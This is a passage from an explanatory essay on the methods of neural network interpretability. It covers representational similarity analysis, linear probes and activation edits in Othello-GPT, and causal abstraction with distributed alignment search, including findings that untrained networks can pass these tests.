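| Least-squares | *‖W₂W₁‖²*, the size of the whole function | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | *‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²*, hidden activations and output weights | The training data fix it |
| Minimum weight norm | *‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²*, all the weights | The training data fix it |

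A network with one hidden unit shows why the third type fixes the scale. Suppose the network has to copy an input whose squares add up to 1 over the training set. It can multiply the input by any nonzero *c* and then by *1/c*. The quantity to minimise is *c² + 1/c²*, which is 2 when *c* is 1 and 100.01 when *c* is 10. With more units, the same kind of minimisation rules out every change except rotations and reflections, which do not change the similarity matrix.

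The other two types allow the hidden states to vary far more. For a task that links items to positions in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found a solution with no training error in which the hidden states of the items form a picture of an elephant. They also moved networks at random among solutions of one type, without changing the function. Whenever a comparison involved a least-squares network, the RSA score drifted unpredictably, even if both networks computed the same function. Scores between networks of the last two types stayed constant, but they were imperfect when the two networks were of different types, because the minimum-weight matrix reflects the statistics of the inputs as well as the hierarchy.

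Robustness to noise in the weights forces a network into one of the last two types, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the input do not. A random error in an output weight does more damage when the hidden activation it multiplies is larger, and a random error in an input weight does more damage when the output weight that follows is larger. The solutions least affected by these errors are exactly those with the minimum representation norm.

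These results show which differences are possible, but ordinary training may not produce most of them. When Braun and colleagues trained a non-linear network on handwritten digits, starting from small weights, its similarity matrix reflected the digit classes. They then rearranged the hidden activations of 1,024 digits into a picture of two elephants while keeping every predicted class in the training set the same. So hidden activations can also vary in non-linear networks without changing the predicted classes, but Braun and colleagues needed a special optimisation procedure to produce this variation.

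Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks remove most of this freedom. Their main theorem is that if two networks' activations are related by a linear map (plus a constant) at two adjacent layers, each unit the task needs in the first network must match a single unit in the second. This is because a common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive ones unchanged, which puts a kink in its response that a linear map cannot remove or move. The theorem is a good reason not to generalise freely from linear networks, which have no kinks. But matching ReLU units can each have their own scale, so the networks in the example with P, Q and R could match perfectly and still have their distances in a different order.

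### How much freedom a transformer has

Cain leaves open how far the freedom extends to transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most later language models. The answer depends on where in the model a researcher records the activations. The central place is the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Before a layer reads the vector, the model rescales it to a standard size, often by a method called RMSNorm. Stretching one axis would change the vector's overall size and hence every coordinate after rescaling, so fixed weights in the next layer could not undo it. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, conclude that only rotations and reflections are allowed there. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, adds that even these require folding some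 of the normalisation's weights into neighbouring layers, and that without that step one can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. All of these changes preserve the straight-line distances between activation vectors.

| Where the activations come from | Changes that the next weights can undo | Can distances change? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Rotations and reflections at most | No |
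| Feed-forward units in GPT-2 | Reordering | No |
| Feed-forward units in Llama models | Rescaling each unit | Yes |
| Values, the vectors that an attention head moves between positions | Any invertible linear map | Yes |

The entry for Llama's feed-forward units comes from *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) and allows exactly the change in the example. In newer models, the vectors that an attention head compares to decide where to attend are more constrained. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the usual way of encoding word positions restricts rotations of these vectors to separate two-dimensional planes.

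RSA on the residual stream, where many studies take their activations, therefore avoids this particular problem. But just after rescaling the vector, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, and one can multiply that number by ten and divide the following weights by ten without changing the output. Activations recorded at this point can therefore be changed as freely as those in the example. These symmetries also cover only exact copies of a single model, whereas two transformers from separate training runs can behave alike and differ in many other ways.

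### A ring of directions

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example in which the similarity matrix changes even though no activation is rescaled. Four neurons with preferred directions 90 degrees apart encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or zero if the cosine is negative. The whole set of preferred directions can be rotated by any angle *φ*.

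We can test the neurons with the directions north, east, south and west. If their preferred directions are the same four, each input activates one neuron, with strength 1. The four activation patterns are then all √2 apart, so the distance matrix doesn't indicate a circle. If we turn the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons with strength 0.71, and neighbouring inputs share one of them. The distance between north and east falls to 1, while the distance between north and south stays at √2, so the distance matrix now has the structure of a ring. In both cases a linear readout recovers the direction perfectly.

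The two networks still differ in what a linear probe can decode. In the first, a linear probe can separate north and south from east and west, because every direction has its own neuron. In the second, the activations for north and south add up to the same vector as those for east and west, so no linear probe can separate the two pairs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth accordingly limit their claim to tasks that treat all directions alike, for which they prove that rotating the preferred directions does not change performance if the readout rotates with them. Performance on a task that singles out the compass points depends on the angle of the preferred directions.

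The result also depends on the choice of inputs. Across all directions, the two networks produce the same set of activations, but each activation corresponds to a different direction in each network. Four test inputs can exaggerate the difference between the networks, and another choice of inputs might hide it.

### Features computed equally well

The opposite problem arises when networks look alike because of one prominent feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two features of a string of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even on new strings, through separate outputs of the same kind.

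Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations and the hard one for around 5%. This directly affects RSA, because the average squared distance between the activations for two random inputs is twice the total variance. If the features are independent, one with ten times the variance therefore contributes ten times as much to the squared distances.

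In the RSA comparisons, a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained on the same two hard features could look less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features. Results in the 2024 study were much the same with cosine distance.

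The network used the hard feature despite its small share of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction for one feature, the network's answer about that feature flipped, while its answer about the other stayed the same unless the push was extremely large. The answer about the hard feature took a smaller push to flip. Both features therefore pass a test of the use condition, which no one would expect from RSA.

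Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it. The rest has more to do with how networks compute hard features. A network can work out whether a sum is odd in several ways, each of which produces a different pattern of intermediate results. Two networks with a low RSA score may therefore compute the same answer by different steps. Some image classifiers in the study showed the opposite bias.

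### Can relations alone fix content?

Laakso and Cottrell's proposal fails if we apply it to raw distances, because networks with the same function can have different distances, and two networks can have a high similarity score even when one computes something the other does not. But a defender could choose the relations between states more carefully and ask whether they determine what each state stands for.

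Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network has ten output neurons, one per digit, and Lässig shuffled them so that a neuron's position no longer showed which digit it stood for. Lässig then tried to recover the digits from the cosine similarities between the neurons' incoming weights. To do this, Lässig averaged the similarity matrices of five networks whose labels were known, tried all 3,628,800 orderings of a shuffled network's neurons, and chose the ordering whose similarity matrix was closest to that average.

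For networks trained with dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, this method identified every neuron correctly in all ten test networks. For ordinarily trained networks, its accuracy was 38%, compared with 10% for guessing, and many wrong orderings fitted almost as well as the right one. The two kinds of network classified digits almost equally well, so this is another case of networks with nearly the same performance but different internal relations.

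Symmetry limits the method. With only two neurons, it did no better than chance, because swapping them leaves their similarity unchanged. The ring of directions has the same problem. If we relabel north as east, east as south and so on, every distance stays the same, so we cannot tell from the distances alone which activation stands for north.

The experiment also compares weights, whereas RSA compares activations. The experiment's success depends on labels that the relations did not supply. The similarities show a neuron's position in a known pattern, but matching that position to a digit requires the five labelled networks. Lässig answers that the method discovers structure already present in the networks instead of imposing a convention, and notes that it works across networks of different shapes. A second classifier could also identify from the similarities whether a network had been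 trained on digits or clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks, but it too was trained on networks whose training data were known.

Relations can therefore narrow down the content only when the candidates are already known, as they are for ten digits. Other candidates could fit the same relations, just as the curve of years in GPT-2 would fit any other variable with the same spacing. If someone trained a network on ten invented symbols that resembled one another in the same pattern as the digits, the method might well label one of its output neurons "three".

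## The board in Othello-GPT: changing a state to test whether it is used

Changing a network's internal states can show what it does with them, which comparing distances cannot, but the researcher has to know what effect to expect. The rules of the board game Othello let the researcher work this out. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight grid. Each new disc must enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the enclosed discs then change colour. The list of moves determines the exact position on the board, which in turn determines which moves are legal. If an edit to a network's activations really changes a white disc to black in its representation of the board, the rules therefore determine how its predictions should change.

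### A network that sees only moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of tokens such as "E3", each naming one of the 60 playable squares. The input included no board or rules, and nothing in it indicated that E3 and E4 are neighbours. The network was trained only to predict the next move.

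On new games, Othello-GPT's top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that open at C5, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate over all layers.

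| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A probe with a hidden layer was far from recovering the correct board from the untrained network's activations, even though these also carry information about the moves. This suggests that the probe of the trained network was not working out the board from the moves by itself, though such a probe might in principle do so.

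### Changing one square

To test for use, Li and colleagues took a position and chose one disc to flip. They adjusted the activation *x* in small steps,

*x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x*,

where *L* is the non-linear probe's loss on the board with the flipped disc and *α* is the step size. They made this edit at a middle layer and repeated it after every later layer, because the network could otherwise restore the original disc from the earlier moves.

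If *N* moves are legal on the edited board, the network's *N* most probable moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted every illegal move among the network's top *N* and every legal move missing from them. The average was 2.68 errors without an edit and 0.12 with one. Each wrong move adds two errors, one for the illegal move and one for the legal move it displaces, so at least 94% of the edits must have produced exactly the right set.

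They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, and editing the activations cut the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. An interchange intervention could not have tested these boards, because there is no game to copy the activation from, and the network could not have learned from its training games which moves are legal on them. The result suggests that later layers apply something like the rules to the squares one by one, even in combinations that never occur. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, retrained the network and confirmed that edits work about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards.

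This is the pattern that Harding's test for use requires, in an unusually precise form. The edits are also relevant to the error condition. After an edit, the state misrepresents the actual game, and the network chooses moves that are illegal in that game but legal on the board the state represents. But the researchers caused these errors. To test natural mistakes, one could use the version of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained on championship games. Its top choice is illegal 5.17% of the time. If misrepresentation explains those mistakes, the illegal moves should usually be legal on the board that a probe reads from the activations.

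### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Because linear probes performed poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board non-linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise, and concluded that the encoding is linear.

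| Probe on the trained network | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when *m · t* = +1. Black discs therefore have (*m*, *t*) equal to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white discs have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both sets have their midpoint at (0, 0), so no straight line separates them. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but not multiply them, while a hidden layer can approximate the product. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that found the empty squares and guessed every colour would score roughly 75%, which is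 what the linear probe achieved.

In hindsight, the labels "mine" and "yours" suit the task better than "black" and "white". A move is legal if it encloses a line of your discs between two of mine, whichever color I am playing. A rule in terms of black and white would need two versions, one for each player.

Nanda and colleagues could now edit the board by adding a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. Flipping discs this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

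Within a single position, changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" is the same as changing its colour, so one successful edit can't show whether the model represents ownership or colour. The evidence comes from comparing turns, because the direction for "mine" stands for a black disc when Black is to move and a white disc when White is. A fixed direction for "black" would have to work the same way on both turns, and the linear probes found no such direction.

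### How the choice of variable changes the verdict

If we know whose turn it is, we can convert either description of the board into the other without loss. The choice between them therefore doesn't change how much information the activations carry, but it greatly affects whether a linear probe can extract it.

The choice of labels can even determine whether the network seems to have computed anything. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on a summary of the moves that includes who placed each disc and how long ago, but leaves out all flips. These classifiers correctly labelled 80% of squares as black, white or empty. A linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations scored 74%, so a researcher using those labels would have no evidence that the network tracks flips. With "mine" and "yours" in place of black and white, the classifiers scored 81% and the linear probe 99%.

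Nanda and colleagues say that researchers projected their preconceptions when they chose the original labels. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Newton's law uses the squared distance, so the square may be the more natural variable for that network, even though the neuron looks like a non-linear code for distance.

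A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong description. But someone who tries enough descriptions will eventually find one that fits. The same freedom weakened the logarithmic fit for years in GPT-2. For Othello, the edits provide a separate check, because the probes were trained without using the network's move predictions.

### Criteria for a world model

Researchers often say that Othello-GPT has a "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the term a formal definition. It has these parts:

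| Part | Meaning | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | The world | Games in progress |
| *α: W → X* | Observation, which produces the input | Writing down the list of moves |
| *f₁: X → Z* | The network up to some layer | Layers 1 to 6, for example |
| *f₂: Z → Y* | The rest of the network | The remaining layers, which give probabilities for 60 moves |
| *φ: W → M* | A simplified description of the world | The board as mine, yours and empty |
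| *g: Z → M* | A readout from the activations | A linear probe |

The activations contain the world model *M* if, for every state of the world *w*,

*g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)*.

We can get a board from a game either by looking at the game directly or by writing down its moves, running the network and applying the probe. If both methods always give the same board, the diagram of these maps commutes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg regard *M* as a kind of homomorphic image of the world. They require *g* and *φ* to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance, since otherwise we could pick any *g* and define *φ* as whatever *g* returns. They also accept approximate equality. Othello-GPT meets these conditions, although 99.6% accuracy per square means about one wrong square in every four boards on average.

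So far the definition requires only readable information. Further conditions exclude trivial cases and connect the model to the output.

The **Learned** condition requires that no function as simple as *g* can recover *M* directly from the input. Whether a square is empty or occupied fails this condition, because a square outside the centre is occupied if and only if its token appears in the list of moves, which a linear function of the input can detect. Which player owns each disc meets the condition, because ownership depends on the flips. In Brodjian and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe on the raw moves made 79% fewer errors than always guessing each square's most common state, and a linear probe on the trained network made 97.5% fewer.

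**Emergent** means that no equally simple function can recover *M* from the output. If one could, the task itself would have forced the network to compute *M*. Othello-GPT meets this criterion because different boards can allow the same legal moves, so even a perfect prediction of the legal moves does not determine the board.

A model is causally complete if the output depends on *Z* only through *M*, so that *f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z))* for some function *φ₂*. A weaker condition applies this equation to one aspect of the output, such as which moves are most probable, and the edits are strong evidence that it holds. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing it on activations that no real input produces, and the edits to unreachable boards provide this test.

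A world model may be local, applying only to some states of the world. The evidence for Othello-GPT covers legal play and small departures from it.

A state can meet the other conditions without meeting the causal one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read "mine" and "yours" even from a one-layer Othello network. But according to Brodjian and colleagues, the same study found that edits can fail in shallow networks, and in late layers of deeper ones, even when the board is still easy to read.

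### Many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves. One objection is that neither step looks like a general procedure. For example, one neuron in the second layer responds when the latest move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It responds regardless of who owns those discs, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it. The same rule does not apply elsewhere on the board.

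This objection concerns how the network computes the board. An eight-layer transformer could not replay a game of up to 60 moves one flip at a time in any case. The resulting state can still represent the board, because it can carry the right information and guide the output however many rules produced it. But a patchwork of rules is more likely to fail in unusual positions, so we should trust the representation less outside the games the network was trained on.

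A finding by Nanda and colleagues is harder to reconcile with causal completeness. From about the middle of the game, the network's provisional predictions sometimes contained exactly the legal moves at an earlier layer than the first one where a probe read the whole board correctly. This became more common towards the end of the game. The network may have shortcuts for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Yet edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The board is therefore one cause of the predictions in that half, but probably not the only one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that the network mixes a world model with brittle heuristics, and that the world model only partly explains the network's behaviour.

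### Does the board carry over to new tasks?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello rely on the board when they learn something new, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled games, and recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that generalises by board should give the same prediction for two games that lead to the same board, and should often give different predictions for different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

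Learning Othello had therefore not helped the networks, and had made their results on the second measure worse. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the board itself, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

This result is compatible with the edits, because it concerns how a network learns rather than what a trained network computes. Brodjian and colleagues found that the board is easiest to edit in the middle layers, after which the network computes the legal moves. Further training starts from a network whose last layers already discard distinctions between boards that don't affect those moves, and a few examples may not be enough to recover them. The result does count against the stronger claim that Othello-GPT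 has a general-purpose model of the board that it would apply to any question about the game.

Two other studies are more favourable, though neither answers this objection directly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested, on the original task, whether networks treat move lists that lead to the same board alike and tell different boards apart. The network trained on random games did well and kept producing almost perfect games after forced detours, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. This makes the original result less likely to be a quirk of one network, but similar features are evidence that the networks contain information about the board, not that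 they use it.

### Simpler rules, weaker edits

Brodjian and colleagues varied the rules of the game but kept the architecture fixed. In some versions, a player could place a disc next to any of their own, and in others, discs never flipped. They edited each network both through a linear probe and with an "inverse map", a small network trained to produce an activation from a board. Probe scores run from 0, for guessing each square's most common state, to 1. Edit scores run from −1, when the predictions still fit the original board, to +1, when they fit the edited one.

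| Rules | Probe on raw moves | Probe on network | Edit through probe | Edit by inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The last row shows most clearly that information can be present in a network without being used. Without flips, the standard placement rule makes every game fill the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour. A probe can therefore read the board perfectly, even from an untrained network. But the trained network never needs to represent colour separately from position, and editing the colour has no effect. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a network keeps only the distinctions that prediction requires. Under the standard rules,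 which include flips, few summaries of a game are simpler than the board and predict equally well, so the network has to track something close to the board.

The third row is different because the legal moves in that game depend on colour. No legal sequence of moves in it leads to a board with a single disc flipped. When the researchers instead flipped two discs of opposite colours, which gives a possible board, the inverse map scored +0.88, while edits through the probe still failed. An inverse map fitted to only one point in the game also succeeded with single flips, scoring +0.86. The network could respond to a changed board, but the probe had not found the directions needed to change it. A failed edit through a probe is therefore much weaker evidence that a state is unused than a successful edit is that it is used.

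## Untrained networks: when a causal test is passed too easily

In the Othello experiments, researchers fitted their probes to the board, not to the network's moves. A newer method searches for the part of an activation whose replacement changes the output as desired, so researchers fit the edit to the same kind of result they later use as evidence. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that if the search is flexible enough, even a language model with random weights can pass this test perfectly.

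### Causal abstraction

The method comes from causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (*B₁*) and whether the second does (*B₂*), then checks whether *B₁* and *B₂* are equal.

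To claim that the network implements this algorithm, we need a map *τ* from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. We also need to pair each intervention *i* on the network *L* with an intervention *ω(i)* on the algorithm *H*. The claim is true if, for all these interventions,

*τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))*.

In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as intervening on the algorithm. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". We then copy in the state for *B₁* from an input whose first pair doesn't match. In the algorithm, neither pair now counts as matching, so the network should switch to "yes".

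Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm, measured on data not used for fitting. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing scores 50%.

### Distributed alignment search

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so copying a few of them can fail even if the network uses it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns which directions to copy:

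1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations *h_b* and *h_s*.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix *R*, which rotates or reflects them.
3. Replace the first *k* coordinates of *Rh_b* with those of *Rh_s*.
4. Undo the rotation and run the remaining layers.
5. Adjust *R* to bring the output closer to the algorithm's answer, keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeat with other pairs.

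A version called Boundless DAS also learns *k*, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect it first computes *S = x₁ + x₂*. Its two hidden units are *h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8x₃* and *h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6x₃*, and its output is *−0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂*, which equals *S + x₃*. The base input 1 + 2 + 4 produces the activation (−1.4, 4.8), and the source input 5 + 3 + 1 produces (4, 7). Replacing the base's *S* of 3 with the source's 8 should change the output from 7 to 8 + 4 = 12.

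| Copied from the source | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (4, 4.8) | 5.92 |
| Second unit | (−1.4, 7) | 10.08 |
| Position along (0.6, 0.8) | (1.6, 8.8) | 12 |

Neither unit works alone. DAS starts from an arbitrary direction and rotates it until the outputs are right for many pairs. In this network, that happens only at (0.6, 0.8) or the opposite direction.

### From implementing an algorithm to representing a variable

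*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this theory to answer an old question about when a physical system carries out a computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that simple accounts make the answer trivial, because we can map the successive states of almost any object onto the steps of a program. David Chalmers replied that the causal relations among the object's parts must also match those in the program.

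Geiger and colleagues make that reply precise. On their definition, a system implements an algorithm if we can redescribe the system's states by a one-to-one translation, such as a rotation, and then group the new variables so that they behave like the algorithm's variables under every intervention on the algorithm. Whether a system meets the definition depends on which translations are permitted. The definition is appealing because it supports causal explanation, since we can use the algorithm to predict correctly what would happen if its variables had different values.

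On their view, an internal state can get its content from its role in such an algorithm. Suppose the second pair is two faces, and *B₂* records whether they have the same expression. In normal runs *B₂* is correct about the faces, which meets the information condition, and the answer depends on *B₂*, which meets the use condition. A network state that plays the role of *B₂* inherits *B₂*'s content. A successful swap is evidence that both conditions are met, since the copied state must carry the source's value and later layers must respond to it.

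Errors are harder to accommodate. If we set *B₂* to "different" when the faces match, the algorithm gives a wrong answer because of a wrong state. But suppose a trained network makes a mistake on one pair of faces. The simple algorithm then describes the network imperfectly, while a longer one that includes the mistake describes it perfectly and implies no misrepresentation. This is the same problem as the cow at night. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for instance if the larger system tends to correct such mistakes. The error condition therefore requires a reason to prefer some algorithms over others, which causal abstraction alone does not provide.

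### Any algorithm in almost any network

DAS permits only rotations and reflections, but the definition allows other translations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if every one-to-one map is permitted, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
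- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has room to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is less demanding than it looks. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights satisfy it with probability one.

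The proof constructs a map that gives each activation a different value on every coordinate. This is possible because countably many inputs produce only countably many activations, and there are uncountably many real numbers. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, and therefore the value of every variable in every algorithm.

The second stage deals with swapped vectors, which have some coordinates from the source and the rest from the base. No ordinary input produces such a vector, so the first stage has not determined where the inverse map should send it. Whoever constructs the map can identify both inputs from the vector, work out the algorithm's answer, and send the vector to an unused activation that makes the network give that answer. There are always enough unused activations, because small changes to an activation don't change the network's answer.

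In the adding example, the two inputs, 5 + 3 + 1 and 1 + 2 + 4, can be recovered from the mixture, and the inverse map can send the mixture to any unused activation whose output is 12. The same construction works for an algorithm that starts with *x₂ + x₃*. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to give different inputs different activations and be able to produce every answer. This is a causal counterpart of Newman's objection, since we learn little from the existence of a suitable map if we may choose any map. Geiger and colleagues consider this a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, because these maps satisfy the causal requirements that philosophers had added to block those earlier arguments.

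### Aligning models that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that it can be found in practice. To test this, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can learn non-linear one-to-one maps. They first tested small three-layer networks trained to compare two pairs. IIA for the algorithm with *B₁* and *B₂* fell sharply in the third layer when they used rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer when they used non-linear maps. With non-linear maps, IIA exceeded 80% even in networks with random weights.

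Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm they knew. Let *P*, *Q* and *R* stand for whether each of three pairs matches. The formulas "(*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*)" and "*Q* and (*P* or *R*)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables. They trained the networks to hold the first formula's intermediate variables in the second layer. With rotations, IIA in that layer was perfect for the first formula and about 75% for the second. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared, so the test could no longer identify which algorithm the networks had learned.

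Sutter and colleagues then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben met. Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Ann". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100% in untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task. Sutter and colleagues could still align them with the algorithm, but less accurately after training than before it.

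A model that can't do the task can still pass the test because interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) counts only runs in which activations are swapped. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, so the model gives its usual answer. After a swap, the inverse map can turn the result into an activation that produces the right answer.

The complexity of the map needed for a high score was more informative than the score itself. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, while one-layer and two-layer maps became perfect only as training progressed. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Training seems to put the information into a form that can be exchanged using a simpler map.

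In practice, even the flexible maps do not guarantee a high score for every algorithm. On the task with two pairs, IIA stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stores the first object and leaves every comparison to the last step. A non-linear map fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but could not exceed 55% on a training set of 1.28 million.

### Restricting the map

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. One argument for this is that a later layer can easily read a variable that lies along a fixed direction. Sutter and colleagues lean toward this view because rotation scores tracked the model's ability, but they admit they cannot justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

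A linear test can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carried digit in two versions of a language model that solves four-digit arithmetic problems. Swapping the best subspace produced the predicted answer on only 1.6% of new problems in one version and 12.5% in the other. The models might still encode the carried digit non-linearly, or the search might have missed a linear encoding. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pre-trained large language model encodes non-linearly, although some small recurrent networks do encode variables this way. But most of the research they review looked only for linear encodings, so it would probably have missed non-linear ones.

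A stricter restriction is to swap whole components, with no learned map. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with attention heads in GPT-2, on a task like the one with Ann and Ben. It tests all 16,384 subsets of 14 heads to find the smallest that carries the answer. This assumes that heads are the right units, and the search can still produce false positives. When no subset quite reached the required success rate, estimates from 100 prompts wrongly indicated 38% of the time that one did.

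Researchers could instead allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. This requires a way to measure complexity and a decision about how much weight to give it against accuracy, and the earlier debate about probes settled neither. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial safeguards against contrived maps: assigning each variable a separate part of the system, penalising maps that ignore causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. The construction in Sutter and colleagues' proof meets the first and third, so those two help only if something else limits the map.

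Fitting the map to the variable instead of the output, as in the Othello experiments, removes much of the freedom that the proof relies on. But the researcher must then know the variable's value for each input, and the probe may again find a copy of the variable that the network doesn't use.

### Testing on new inputs

In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for the test, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the fully trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100% and rotations did reasonably well. The maps for the untrained model had apparently relied on particular names.

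Geiger and colleagues base their reply to the triviality result on this kind of test. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, every suitable network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, but argue that this explains little unless it helps to predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child uses *B₁* and *B₂* to compare pairs of shapes and faces, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A map that follows the network's own encoding might give us reason to expect this, but a contrived one does not. They cite a 2025 study in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether models would solve altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

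This remedy assumes that we know which new inputs belong to the same task. The test may also succeed on only some of them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then looks for groups in which nearly all the inputs are linked to one another. This can reveal that a model follows the proposed algorithm on one kind of input but does something else on another, a difference that an average IIA would hide.

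### Comparing with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a significance test. The researcher applies the whole method, including any fitting, to *B* networks with new random weights and computes

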